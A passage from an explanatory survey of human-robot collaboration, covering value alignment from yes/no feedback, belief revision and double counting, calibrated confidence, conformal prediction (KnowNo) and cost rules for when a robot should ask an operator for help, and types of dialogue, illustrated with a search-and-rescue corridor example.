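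Zhang and Williams compared EPike with their own version of Pike, an earlier planner that assumes everybody knows the same feasible plans. Their version treats its own beliefs as shared by everyone. The test tasks were variations on the drink example, word puzzles, search and rescue, and randomly generated sequences of actions. They ran each hand-made case 20 times. In the random cases, the two agents disagreed about up to three constraints. Given enough computing time, EPike succeeded more often than Pike, and it always failed less often. Most of its unsuccessful runs ended in a standstill, usually because it ran out of time before finding a good action.

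This result is weak evidence about working with people, because each run paired two copies of the same program, so EPike's partner reasoned exactly as EPike expected. Pike was also bound to struggle on tasks that violate its main assumption. The timing results are more informative. EPike slows down considerably as the number of disagreements grows, so it takes longest to decide in the situations it was made for. Before the task starts, someone also has to give it a list of the worlds the human might believe in, and the list must include the true one. This is easy for a drink with two possible constraints. The list of an operator's possible misconceptions about a collapsed building would be much longer, and the robot would have to work most of them out from what the operator says.

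### Learning priorities from yes and no

A person and a robot can have the same goals but rank them differently. The operator may want the search finished in ten minutes even if it misses a room, while the robot is set to check every room however long it takes. In this research, *value alignment* means getting the robot to rank goals as the person does. Li, Shi and colleagues note in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* that researchers often model it as a game between a human and a robot.

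Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, tested alignment in both directions, with robots learning a person's priorities while the person learned the robots' current estimate of those priorities. In a computer game, a human commander sends three robot scouts across an unknown map of 20 by 20 squares. The scouts must find a safe path to the far corner while pursuing four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. Each commander received percentages, adding up to 100, for the importance of each goal. The scouts didn't know these percentages and began by assuming 25 for each.

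In every round, each scout proposed a move and the commander accepted or rejected it. The scouts then revised their estimate of the percentages and acted on it. A scout whose move was rejected made a new plan and carried it out without asking again, so commanders could not steer the scouts by rejecting moves until they got the one they wanted.

The scouts learned from each answer through a model of how a commander decides. For each proposal they estimated how the mission would go on the four goals with the proposal (f) and without it (g), and assumed that the chance of acceptance was:

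`P(accept) = exp(β w·f) / (exp(β w·f) + exp(β w·g))`

Here w is the list of four weights, w·f is the weighted sum of the results, and β expresses how reliably the commander picks the better option. Suppose a detour gains 0.4 on exploration and loses 0.3 on time, and β is 10. A commander who weights all four goals equally accepts the detour with probability 0.56, while one who gives time a weight of 0.7 and exploration 0.1 accepts it with probability 0.15. A rejection is therefore evidence that the commander cares about time, and the scouts shift their estimate in that direction.

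The scouts also assumed that the commander was trying to teach them. Three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways, and a helpful commander picks the combination that brings the scouts' estimate closest to the true weights. The scouts therefore compared the combination they received with the seven others and also drew a conclusion from the commander's choice not to send those. People reason similarly when they hear that a friend likes "warm" coffee and infer that the friend doesn't like it hot.

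Yuan and colleagues had the scouts propose the plan they currently thought best. If all three proposals ignored the suspicious devices, a commander who cared about devices could see that the scouts had misunderstood. The scouts could have learned fastest by proposing whatever they were least sure about, but such proposals would have looked erratic and misrepresented what the scouts had learned so far.

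The experiment compared three ways of presenting the proposals, with 45 students in each group. The scouts used the same learning method throughout. Agreement in the table is Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

| | Proposal only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the commander saw | The proposed path | Also its main benefit | Also its costs and the scouts' changing priorities |
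| Agreement between the scouts' estimate and the true priorities | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Commander's estimate of the scouts' priorities | No improvement | Improved, and settled three-quarters of the way through | Improved, and settled halfway through |
| Average playing time | 20.8 min | 22.5 min | 32.3 min |

The second row shows that the scouts learned more when they explained themselves. The difference appeared within the first quarter of the game and lasted to the end. Explaining gives a scout no new information about the commander, so the commanders must have given more useful answers because they understood what they were answering. Similarly, Scalise and colleagues found that people changed their instructions after learning how the robot plans.

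Agreement was still modest. Four goals make six pairs, and ignoring ties, a τ of 0.5 means that the scouts put about three-quarters of the pairs in the right order. A τ of 0.2 means they got 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

Full explanations helped the scouts no more than brief ones did, since the difference between 0.4 and 0.5 was not statistically significant. They did help commanders judge what the scouts were trying to do, but this is partly due to the experiment's design, because the full explanations described the scouts' priorities and the experimenters then asked about those priorities. Full explanations also took almost ten minutes longer. For an operator in a hurry, one sentence on the main benefit of a proposal seems better. The three groups did not differ in how much they trusted the scouts. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this may be because the scouts always reached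 the far corner eventually.

Several features of the study limit how well its results apply to real work. The researchers removed 13 participants as statistical outliers, seven of them from the full-explanation group. The commanders followed fixed priorities assigned by the experimenters, whereas a real operator may stop caring about unexplored rooms if the ceiling starts to collapse. Yuan and colleagues left the effect of better alignment on task performance to later work. Because every group had the same scouts, the experiment shows the value of explanations but does not test the assumption that commanders teach.

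A robot can also disclose a gap in what it has learned about a person's priorities. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm working at a table says which feature of the scene it is uncertain about, such as a laptop, and asks the person to demonstrate what to do. The person can then choose a demonstration in which the laptop matters.

### How a report changes a belief

Goals and priorities are for the operator to state, and he can hardly be wrong about his own. He can be wrong about the corridor, and so can the robot, which makes it harder to say what a robot should do with a statement of fact. Briggs and Scheutz give the simplest answer in a set of rules that update a robot's beliefs after every percept and every utterance. A robot applies them to any conversation within earshot, including those between others. The main rules are these:

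| Event | What the robot adds to its beliefs |
|---|---|
| It perceives an agent at a place | The agent is there |
| An agent says where it is, where it is going or what it is doing | The statement is true |
| A asks B where B is | A wants to know where B is |
| A orders B to go to a place | B has the goal of being there; A wants to hear when B arrives; A wants to know whether B heard |
| B says "OK" to that order | B heard the order and has the goal |
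| A says "OK" when B reports its position | A no longer wants to know B's position |

A single order thus produces three beliefs, two of them about what the operator wants to know. These two explain why the transport says "OK" at once and later announces, without being asked again, that it has reached alpha. They also show how one set of rules can handle the ambiguity of "OK", whose meaning depends on the utterance before it.

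Before adding a belief, the robot removes any existing belief that contradicts it, so it always keeps the newest information. Briggs and Scheutz assume that nobody lies, and in their demonstration with the drone and the transport, nobody was mistaken either. The rule would cause trouble in corridor A. The range sensor detects a surface, so the robot believes that the corridor is blocked. The operator says that it is clear, so the robot replaces "blocked" with "clear". A moment later, the next range reading changes the belief back to "blocked". The robot would keep switching between the two beliefs and act on whichever report came last.

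Azhar and Sklar's robot avoids some of this by revising its beliefs only after a dialogue has ended. It still has to decide what to believe at that point, which is easier if it holds beliefs with degrees of confidence. A robot that gives "blocked" a probability of 0.7 can lower that probability when the operator disagrees, without discarding what its sensor detected.

### Putting probabilities into English

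Probabilities are awkward to communicate when a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose the robot has heard a faint sound and is estimating where a survivor might be. It assigns a probability to every spot on the floor plan, perhaps with the highest values near the stairwell and behind the kitchen. It could send the operator a coloured map, but he may be watching or handling something else.

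Tse and Campbell's *Human–Robot Communications of Probabilistic Beliefs via a Dirichlet Process Mixture of Statements* presents a method for describing such a distribution in English. It judges a description by its *semantic correctness*, which is whether the words are true of the distribution, and its *information preservation*, which is how much of the distribution the words keep. Improving one can worsen the other. "The survivor is somewhere in the building" is almost certainly correct but nearly useless, while "the survivor is near the stairwell" is informative but leaves out the kitchen.

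No single phrase describes a distribution with two separate peaks well, so Tse and Campbell combine several statements into a "mixture of statements". For the survivor, this might be "probably near the stairwell, possibly behind the kitchen". The Dirichlet process in the title is a statistical technique for choosing the number of components in a mixture from the data. Here the components are statements, so more complicated beliefs get longer descriptions.

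They evaluated the method by measuring the information lost, how well people did in a collaborative task and whether people rated the expressions as correct. They concluded that it communicates probabilistic information effectively. However, if the robot's probabilities are badly calibrated, an accurate English description of them will contain the same error.

### Combining evidence, and counting it twice

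When the operator answers with his own information, the robot needs to combine it with the information it already has. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The robot multiplies its current odds that a claim is true by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the new evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.7 that corridor A is blocked, or odds of 7 to 3. The operator, who has just studied a camera image that the robot has not used, reports that the corridor is clear. If such a report is four times as likely when a corridor is clear as when it is blocked, the odds of "blocked" become 7 × 1 to 3 × 4, or 7 to 12, and the probability falls to 7/19, about 0.37. By the robot's updated estimate, the corridor is probably clear, but the robot still has good reason to approach slowly.

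Now suppose that the operator has seen no image. The robot has told him that the corridor is blocked, and a minute later he says over the radio, "Corridor A is blocked." If the robot counts this as independent evidence of the same strength, the odds become 7 × 4 to 3 × 1, or 28 to 3, and the probability rises to about 0.90, although the operator has only repeated the robot's own message. If he says it again and the robot counts it again, the probability reaches 0.97. This mistake is called *double counting*, and it is dangerous because the robot becomes more certain without becoming more accurate. A later report that the corridor is clear would then have to overcome this unjustified added confidence.

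A record of sources prevents this. Each piece of evidence gets a label when it first appears, and each assertion carries the labels of the evidence behind it. The robot's report carries the label for range reading 1, and so does the operator's remark, because it is based on that report. The robot has already counted that reading, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 0.7. If the operator adds that he can see a solid wall in the camera image, the image gets its own label and the robot can count it, which justifies raising the probability to 0.90. Counting range reading 1 twice would also give 0.90, so the robot can't tell from the number alone whether it has double-counted.

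The commitment stores record who asserted what, but not where each claim came from. The robot can find that out by challenging the claim. The corridor protocol allows both "because I can see it" and "because you told me" as reasons, but they should affect the robot's beliefs very differently.

*Multimodal estimation and communication of latent semantic knowledge for robust execution* (Arkin, Park and colleagues, 2020) describes working robots that combine what people tell them with what they measure. The robots handle objects with properties that a camera can't see, such as whether a barrel is full. For each property, the robot counts the observations for and against, and estimates the probability as the share in favour. Without prior knowledge, both counts start at 2. If the operator says that the barrel is full, the count in favour rises to 3 and the probability to 3/5, or 0.6. If the robot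 then pushes the barrel twice and it behaves like an empty one both times, the count against rises to 4 and the probability falls to 3/7, or about 0.43. When the robot is too uncertain to carry out an order, it can keep lifting or poking objects until it is sure enough.

This makes the robot robust against a mistaken operator, because repeated measurements outweigh a single wrong statement. But each statement counts as much as each push, no matter how well the operator could see the barrel. The method also assumes that the statements and the measurements are independent. Arkin and colleagues justify this by noting that people speak when they happen to have something to say, while the robot plans its own pushes.

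Counting each of the operator's remarks as a new observation is reasonable until the robot starts to talk. The robot stores the facts that came from the operator and tells him when a measurement contradicts one of them, for instance that the barrel nearest to it was not heavy. The operator's next remark about the barrel may then repeat what the robot told him, and the robot would count it as a new observation. The robot already stores much of what it would need to avoid this, but it would also have to store what it has told the operator and check his later remarks against that.

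Labels work less well when a person's judgment mixes several sources. An operator who has just heard that the corridor is blocked may look at a dim image and see a wall where he would otherwise have seen plastic. His report partly repeats what he heard and partly adds new evidence, so the right figure lies between 0.70 and 0.90, but he probably couldn't say where. The robot can guard against this by sending the picture and asking what he sees before it reports its own belief. That keeps his evidence independent, but it takes an extra exchange and briefly delays a warning he may need.

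## Stating confidence and deciding when to ask

The robot in corridor A gives "blocked" a probability of 0.7. The operator can use that figure only if he knows how often the robot is right when it reports 0.7. The robot also needs a reliable figure to decide whether its uncertainty is worth an interruption. It must also identify the kind of uncertainty, because some kinds can't be removed by any answer from the operator.

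### Three kinds of unclarity

Researchers on human–robot interaction use the words for doubt loosely. In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) quote one author who describes uncertainty as "also known as ambiguity", and they propose distinguishing three terms. *Uncertainty* is a state of incomplete knowledge. *Vagueness* is the lack of a sharp boundary in a concept. *Ambiguity* is the presence of two or more distinct interpretations of an expression. The instructions in the table come from their paper, and the last column applies the terms to the damaged building.

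| Kind | Instruction | What is unclear | In the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | "Pick up the toy car from under the table" | The robot can't see the car and doesn't know whether it is there | Whether the surface in corridor A is plastic |
| Vagueness | "Clean this table thoroughly" | Nothing fixes how clean is thorough | How much debris makes a room "unsafe" |
| Ambiguity | "Pick up the apple on the table" | There are several apples | Which of two doors "the door on the left" means |

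These three kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. Sun and colleagues have the robot look for the toy car by moving to get a better view, which requires nothing of the person. The robot has to ask or guess which apple the speaker had in mind, because no sensor can show it. Vagueness is harder to handle because the speaker may have no exact boundary in mind either, so the robot would probably do better to propose a standard than to ask for one. Some uncertainty also comes from chance in the environment, such as people walking about unpredictably. The operator can't tell the robot whether the ceiling will hold for the next ten minutes, so asking would waste his time.

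An instruction can be unclear in more than one way. "Move closer to the table" is ambiguous if there are two tables, and vague about how close. The boundaries between categories are also less clear than the summary table suggests. Sun and colleagues count "another room" as ambiguous because a building has many rooms, but a speaker who doesn't care which room the glass goes to doesn't need to be asked. Their paper offers definitions and examples but no experiment, so its value is as a check designers can run before they build a robot that asks clarifying questions.

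### What a stated confidence should mean

*Calibrated confidence* is stated confidence that matches how often the speaker is right. We can check it by sorting the speaker's past statements by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. The invented figures below are for a robot that judged 300 obstacles passable and then tried to cross them.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Times the robot got past | Actual success rate |
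|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 61 | 61% |
| 80% | 100 | 79 | 79% |
| 95% | 100 | 70 | 70% |

This robot is well calibrated at 60% and 80% but badly overconfident at 95%. An operator who had learned to trust its "80%" would mistakenly trust its "95%" more.

A robot's confidence helps an operator tell one case from another only if it is higher when the robot is right than when it is wrong. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. A robot that reports a 70% chance of getting past every obstacle, and gets past 70% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but the operator can't use that figure to tell a plastic sheet from a wall.

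### KnowNo: a threshold with a guarantee

Language models can write plausible plans for a robot and score each one, but the scores are often badly calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that uses the scores without assuming they are well calibrated. Later work on when a robot should ask for help has usually started from KnowNo. In the paper's standard example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter.

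The language model first writes four different candidate actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the options, labeled A to E, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score. Scoring whole sentences instead would distort the results, because a sentence's probability depends on its length.

A statistical method called *conformal prediction* then fixes the score an option needs in order to pass. The designers collect N example situations and label the correct action in each. For example number i, with situation x_i and correct action y_i, they calculate

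`κ_i = 1 − f(x_i, y_i)`

where f is the model's score. A high κ means that the model gave the correct action little weight. They choose a failure rate ε that they can tolerate, sort the κ values from low to high, and take the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value q. In a new situation x, the robot keeps the set of actions

`C(x) = { y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q }`

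If exactly one action passes, the robot carries it out. If several pass, it asks the person to choose among them. The guarantee is that

`P(the correct action is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε`

With 19 examples and ε = 0.15, the position is 20 × 0.85 = 17. If the seventeenth value is 0.80, an action needs a score of at least 0.20 to pass. In corridor A, the model gives 0.52 to driving through the sheet, 0.31 to going round by corridor B, 0.09 to waiting, 0.05 to leaving the building and 0.03 to something else. Two actions pass, so the robot asks. In a clear corridor, "drive on" might score 0.91 and be the only action to pass, so the robot would drive on without asking.

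This works because, if the new situation comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its κ value is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. It falls among the lowest 17 with probability 17/20, or 0.85, and in those cases the correct action passes. This holds even if the model's scores are poor. A poor model produces a larger q and a lower threshold, so more actions pass and the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues found this with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E regardless of their content. KnowNo still met its target, but it needed help in 86% of tasks, compared with 67% when it used a better model.

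Ren and colleagues call the result calibrated confidence, but the calibration applies to the robot and its helper together. A score of 0.52 still doesn't mean that the robot is right 52% of the time.

The team used 400 labelled examples in the experiments. Labelling took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. For multi-step tasks, they scored each example by its worst step so that the guarantee covers the whole sequence. They compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options in order of score until their total score passes a chosen level. They tuned Simple Set to make equally good plans so that they could compare how much help each method needed.

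| Experiment | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot in an office kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | none |
| Arm sorting toy food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | none |

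Asking is clearly helpful, and Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo asked for help 10 to 24% less than the alternative across their experiments. It still asked often, needing help at least once in 92% of trials in the sorting task. Conformal prediction keeps the average number of options small if the scores are close to the true probabilities, but a choice between two options interrupts a person about as much as a choice between four. Ren and colleagues leave reducing the number of interruptions to future work.

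The kitchen robot also completed only 76% of its tasks, against a target of 85%, because it sometimes chose correctly and then failed to carry out the action. The guarantee covers the choice and nothing after it. It also assumes that the new situations resemble the examples, that the text given to the model describes the surroundings correctly and that the person's answer is right. Corridor A strains all of these. Damaged buildings differ from one another, the floor plan predates the damage, and the operator is judging the surface from a dim image. If he wrongly says that the robot can drive through, the guarantee offers no protection. (Whether the robot should obey an answer that it doubts is a question of authority, which comes later.)

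### What later studies found

Success and help rates alone may not show that a robot asks at the wrong times. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) also counted how often a robot asked when the task was unambiguous, and how often it was wrong when it acted without asking. To try to improve these scores, they had people mark the right actions in 400 example tasks, and a language model then wrote explanations of why those actions were right. Given a new task, the model retrieved the three most similar examples and reasoned in the same way before choosing an action. The table gives their results with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household tasks with a safety element. The two conformal methods used a target of 85%.

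| | Success | Asked although the task was clear | Wrong when it did not ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspection with conformal prediction | 87.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspection alone | 96.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo came very close to its 85% target, but it asked for help on about half of the clear tasks and was wrong in a third of the cases where it did not ask. This is possible because the 85% is an average over all tasks, including the many in which a person made the choice. An operator who sees such a robot act without asking therefore can't conclude that it has an 85% chance of being right.

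In the bottom row, the model did best on every measure when it simply named the actions it thought valid. Conformal prediction, which provides a guarantee, made it more cautious and less accurate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and treat it as a trade-off. A designer who can test the robot thoroughly on realistic tasks might reasonably prefer the better results to the guarantee, but would then have no setting that fixes the error rate in advance.

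*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with 1,000 pairs of written kitchen tasks. One task in a pair might be to make coffee in a ceramic mug, and the other just to make coffee in a mug, in a kitchen that has several. In 42% of the pairs, the missing detail is a matter of taste, and the robot should ask. In most of the others, the robot should use common sense. For example, it should wash the vegetables for a salad without asking, because a person who prefers them unwashed can be expected to say so.

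KnowNo and two other conformal methods did poorly with all four language models tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models). The robot usually asked about nearly everything or nearly nothing, and it kept about as many options for the clear version of a task as for the unclear one. A plain prompt that had the model label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" gave more accurate predictions in most cases. The paper's text and table disagree about how often the methods told the two versions apart, so that measure is best left aside. When Ivanova and colleagues repeated the KnowNo experiment on its original, simpler tasks, they got results in line with the original ones, with 79% success and help in 80% of tasks. The poor results therefore seem to come from the new tasks, which have more steps and objects. Current models may well separate clear tasks from unclear ones better. That would improve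 the scores, but the guarantee would still cover only how often the right action is among the options, not whether the robot asks about the right tasks.

*CoFineLLM* (2025) keeps the method but fine-tunes the language model specifically for conformal planning. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) still presents KnowNo as a way to limit risk where nothing can independently check the model's choice, as when an instruction is ambiguous and the robot can't verify which of two bowls the person means. Sun and colleagues observe that KnowNo deals with uncertainty as well as ambiguity but overlooks vagueness. A list of options is little help with a vague word like "thoroughly".

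### Weighing an answer against an interruption

KnowNo lets the designer choose a success rate but does not account for how burdensome a question is or how serious a mistake is, so losing a minute and losing a robot each count as one failure. The rival rule compares the expected losses from asking and from not asking. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) trace this rule to Ronald Howard's 1966 work on the value of information.

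Let the robot be right with probability 0.8, let an error cost 10 and let a question cost 1. If the robot acts on its own judgment, the expected cost is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If it asks somebody who is right 95% of the time and follows the answer, the cost is 1 for the question plus 0.05 × 10 for the remaining errors, or 1.5, so it should ask. If the person is right only 85% of the time, asking costs 1 + 0.15 × 10 = 2.5, and the robot should get on with it. In general, it should ask when

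`(a − p) × L > c`

where p is the probability that the robot is right, a the probability that the answer is right, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a question. With the figures above, the person has to be right more than 90% of the time.

Unlike a success target, the rule shows that a robot that is often wrong should still not ask if the person knows no better. It also shows that the stakes matter as much as the robot's doubt. If a wrong turn in corridor A could bury the robot, so that L is 100, then even the person who is right 85% of the time is worth asking, because the expected gain is 5 and the question still costs 1.

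Its weakness is that somebody has to supply the numbers. Designers can measure p by testing the robot, but a depends on the particular person, and c depends on what that person is doing. Both change during a mission. As Fong's volunteers tired of questions, c went up and a went down. A robot that used the values from the start of the day would ask too often.

### Asking only what changes the plan

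*Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies a penalty to questions about obstacles, in a search-and-rescue setting similar to corridor A. A drone receives a spoken instruction, such as to fetch medicine for an injured person, and maps the objects it detects. If the instruction doesn't identify the target, a language model estimates how likely each object is to be the one meant. When several remain plausible, the drone compares their sizes or distances, or asks.

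Once it knows the target, it looks for routes under different assumptions about which obstacles it can pass. This produces a table that assigns a route to every combination of facts. The drone then chooses the cheapest way of finding out which route applies, with the recursive formula

`V(s) = min over U of [ λ1 + |U| λ2 + E V(s after the answers about U) ]`

Here, s is what the drone knows so far, U is a group of obstacles to ask about at once, and E is the average over the possible answers. Each interruption carries a penalty of λ1, plus λ2 for each obstacle asked about. Fang and colleagues set these to 10 and 1 in simulation. V is 0 once all remaining possibilities lead to the same route.

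Suppose that in the damaged building, corridor A is the shortest route but has the sheet in it, corridor B is the next shortest and has a fallen cabinet, and a much longer route is certainly clear. The robot estimates a 0.6 probability that it can pass the sheet. Asking about the sheet alone carries a penalty of 11, plus a 0.4 probability of a second interruption about the cabinet with another penalty of 11, for an average of 15.4. The robot should ask about both at once, because the penalty is then only 12. If it were 95% sure it could pass the sheet, the average penalty for asking about the sheet alone would be 11 + 0.05 × 11 = 11.55, so it should leave the cabinet for later. It should never ask about an obstacle in a corridor that isn't on any of the candidate routes.

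In 25 simulated scenarios, each run five times, this method always succeeded and needed 56.8% fewer queries than a drone that asked about every doubt. A drone that never asked succeeded in 71% of the simple scenarios and 40% of the complex ones. In a 12 by 6 metre room, a real drone using the method completed all three spoken commands with an average of 1.3 queries, compared with 2.7 when it asked about every doubt. When it asked no questions, it completed one of the three, because it kept flying to the nearest box, which was the wrong one.

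A method that asks about everything is easy to beat, and three commands are very few. Still, the comparison shows that many of a robot's doubts make no difference to what it does next. Fang and colleagues don't apply the cost rule in full, however. Their drone keeps asking until only one route is possible, even if the alternatives differ by a metre, because the formula penalises questions but not longer routes. The drone also treats every answer as true, which would be the more serious omission in corridor A, where the operator may be wrong about the sheet.

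Sometimes the robot doesn't need to ask because it can infer the answer from the person's movements. In a second mode of the same system, the drone works alongside a ground vehicle that a person drives. It uses the vehicle's distance and direction to estimate which task the person is heading for, then joins in if the task needs two or takes a different one if it doesn't. In the real room, the pair finished in 20.6 seconds on average, compared with 27.6 when the drone chose the nearest task. The two modes don't yet work together, so the drone can't start by watching and switch to asking when it can no longer tell what the person intends.

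### When the robot has already failed

After a failed attempt, a robot has to decide whether to act on its own diagnosis or ask somebody what went wrong. Pathak and Krishna built a simulation in which a robot arm drops an object or can't find it. They know the cause of each failure because they introduced it, for example by making the object too heavy or hiding it behind something. Each cause has its own repair. The correct repair adds 1 to the robot's penalty, a wrong one adds 10, and a question adds 3. A script stands in for the person and gives the true cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time.

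If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, acting costs 11 − 10p on average. Asking costs 6 − 1.5p, which still depends on p because the robot falls back on its own diagnosis after an unhelpful reply. The two costs are equal at p = 5/8.5, or about 0.59, and the robot should ask when p is lower. This threshold rises to 0.82 if a question costs 1 and falls to 0.24 if it costs 6. If a question costs 10, the robot should never ask.

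Six open vision-language models, with between 7 and 16 billion parameters, did not come close to following this rule. When shown pictures of the failed attempt, none diagnosed the cause of a dropped object more accurately than always guessing the most common cause would. Their stated confidence did not indicate when they were right. One model gave 50% for every dropped object, and another gave 100% every time, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. Apparent caution also sometimes depended on the order of the answer options. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type that Pathak and Krishna checked, the models declined to give a diagnosis in at least 78% of cases when "cannot be determined" came last in the list, but in no more than 6% when it came first.

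The penalty for asking a question had just as little effect. Given how badly the two models the study examined most closely diagnosed dropped objects, they should have asked when the penalty was below about 5.3 and acted on their own when it was higher. One of them asked every time, whatever the penalty. Another of the six models asked in fewer than 30% of cases even when the penalty was low.

Some of the questions were unnecessary because the robot already had the information. The cause of a dropped object is hardly visible in camera images, but a simple program could identify it from the forces in the wrist and gripper with 99% accuracy. When Pathak and Krishna gave the models ten lines of text summarizing those forces, four of the six began to do better than always guessing the most common cause, though they still got only about half the cases right. If the penalty is 0.5 for reading a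 sensor and 6 or more for asking a question, the sensor is the better choice for four of the models. A robot that can drive a little closer to the plastic sheet should likewise consider doing so before it calls the operator.

When the models did ask, a single reply raised the accuracy of four of them to between 0.70 and 0.81, roughly the person's own reliability. These figures depended on the person naming the cause in the same words as the list of options. Pathak and Krishna then had the script give the same information the way people often do, by mentioning something they noticed, such as that the object "kept sliding right out of the fingers".

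| Model | Names the cause in the robot's terms | Implies it through an observation | Describes what a bystander saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Nano | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-V | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

Two of the models lost a lot of accuracy when the person answered indirectly, and two held up fairly well. The errors came from misreading the wording. For example, when told that only half of the object was visible, one model concluded that the instruction had used a name the robot didn't know. For Cosmos3-Nano, the loss is large enough to make asking worse than acting, even when the person answers truthfully. Its accuracy after an indirect answer is 0.48, so asking costs 3 + 1 + 0.52 × 10 = 9.2, while acting on its own poor diagnosis costs between 7.1 and 7.9. In the cost rule, a therefore has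 to stand for the chance that the robot ends up with the right answer, which depends on the robot's understanding as well as the person's knowledge.

The questions were poor. The two models examined most closely never asked an open question about what had gone wrong. They nearly always asked the person to confirm or rule out a particular cause, usually one they already favoured, even when they had just said that the cause could not be determined. This made no difference in the study, because the scripted answers did not depend on the wording. A real person might well answer "no", which would give the robot little information.

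The test sets were small, with 35 or 36 episodes for each type of failure, and no people took part. Larger models may do better. But Pathak and Krishna's advice doesn't depend on how good the model is. They suggest staging failures before the robot goes into service, measuring how often it diagnoses each type correctly, and setting the threshold from that record and the local costs. In their tests, a single measured accuracy for each type of failure worked better than the models' own confidence in each case. For a search robot, this would mean testing it on sheets, doors and rubble beforehand, and again whenever the software changes.

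### Letting people say how unsure they are

Most systems give the operator no way to express his own doubts. He can tell a robot that the survivor is in the kitchen, but not that she is probably in the kitchen and possibly on the stairs. Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2025), in *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication*, built the Uncertainty Expression System, which lets the user mark possible locations on a map before the robot sets out. It offers three interfaces. In the precision interface, the user picks points and sets a probability for each with a slider. In the paint interface, the user colours the map, more brightly where the object is more likely to be. In the rank interface, the user lists points from most to least likely, without giving probabilities.

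Twenty-eight people from the US Naval Research Laboratory tried all three online. The robot in the scenario had to put an umbrella into a bag without knowing where either was. The researchers gave each participant three possible places for each object, with their likelihoods, which stayed available while they used the interface. The team then simulated a robot searching 50 times with each participant's input.

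| | Precision | Paint | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability, out of 100 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 76.4 |
| Errors in the order of places (lower is better) | 1.06 | 2.74 | 1.23 |
| Average length of the robot's search, in steps | 32.3 | 31.3 | 40.3 |

People found ranking easier than setting sliders, took 28% less time to do it, and ordered the places about as accurately. Painting produced the most ordering errors because the brush also coloured neighbouring places. This did not harm the search, and Porfirio and colleagues suspect it may even have helped by making the robot look around the general area. The search was longest with rankings, but no difference in length between any two interfaces was statistically significant.

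People may still have reason to give numbers. The simulated robot went to the most likely place first and then to the next, so it used only the order, and the simulation barely tested whether exact numbers help. Exact probabilities would matter to a robot that applies the cost rule. An operator who is 90% sure of the kitchen and one who is 51% sure would both rank it first, but only the second gives the robot much reason to check with somebody else before making a long detour.

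The participants were also copying likelihoods that the researchers had supplied, so the study measured how well people can enter a belief into each interface but did not test whether their own beliefs would be calibrated. If the operator says he is 90% sure that the surface is plastic, the robot needs a record of how often he has been right when he said 90%, just as he needs such a record for the robot.

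## Settling disagreements and dividing the work

The operator may be 90% sure that the surface in corridor A is plastic, while the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the corridor being blocked. Exchanging these figures exposes the disagreement but doesn't settle it. How they should continue depends on what they disagree about. One may lack a fact the other has, they may hold opposite beliefs or prefer different routes, or each may want the other to do the work.

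### Five kinds of dialogue

Walton and Krabbe classified dialogues by what the participants know at the start and what they want from the exchange. Five of their types matter for a joint task.

| Type | Starting position | Aim | In the damaged building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | One party lacks an answer and thinks the other has it | Pass on the answer | The robot asks whether the plan shows a second door to the kitchen |
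| Inquiry | Neither party has the answer | Work it out together | They try to find out where the smoke comes from |
| Persuasion | The parties hold conflicting beliefs | Change the other's belief | They argue about whether corridor A is blocked |
| Negotiation | Both want something scarce | Bargain over who gets what | They divide the remaining battery charge between mapping and searching |
| Deliberation | They must act and have not chosen how | Decide together what to do | They choose between corridors A and B |

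(Their sixth type, the eristic dialogue, is a quarrel.)

People easily confuse persuasion with deliberation. According to *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), a persuasion dialogue has rules that define a winner and a loser, and it can end when one party retracts its original claim. In a deliberation, the operator can switch from corridor A to corridor B without having been wrong about anything.

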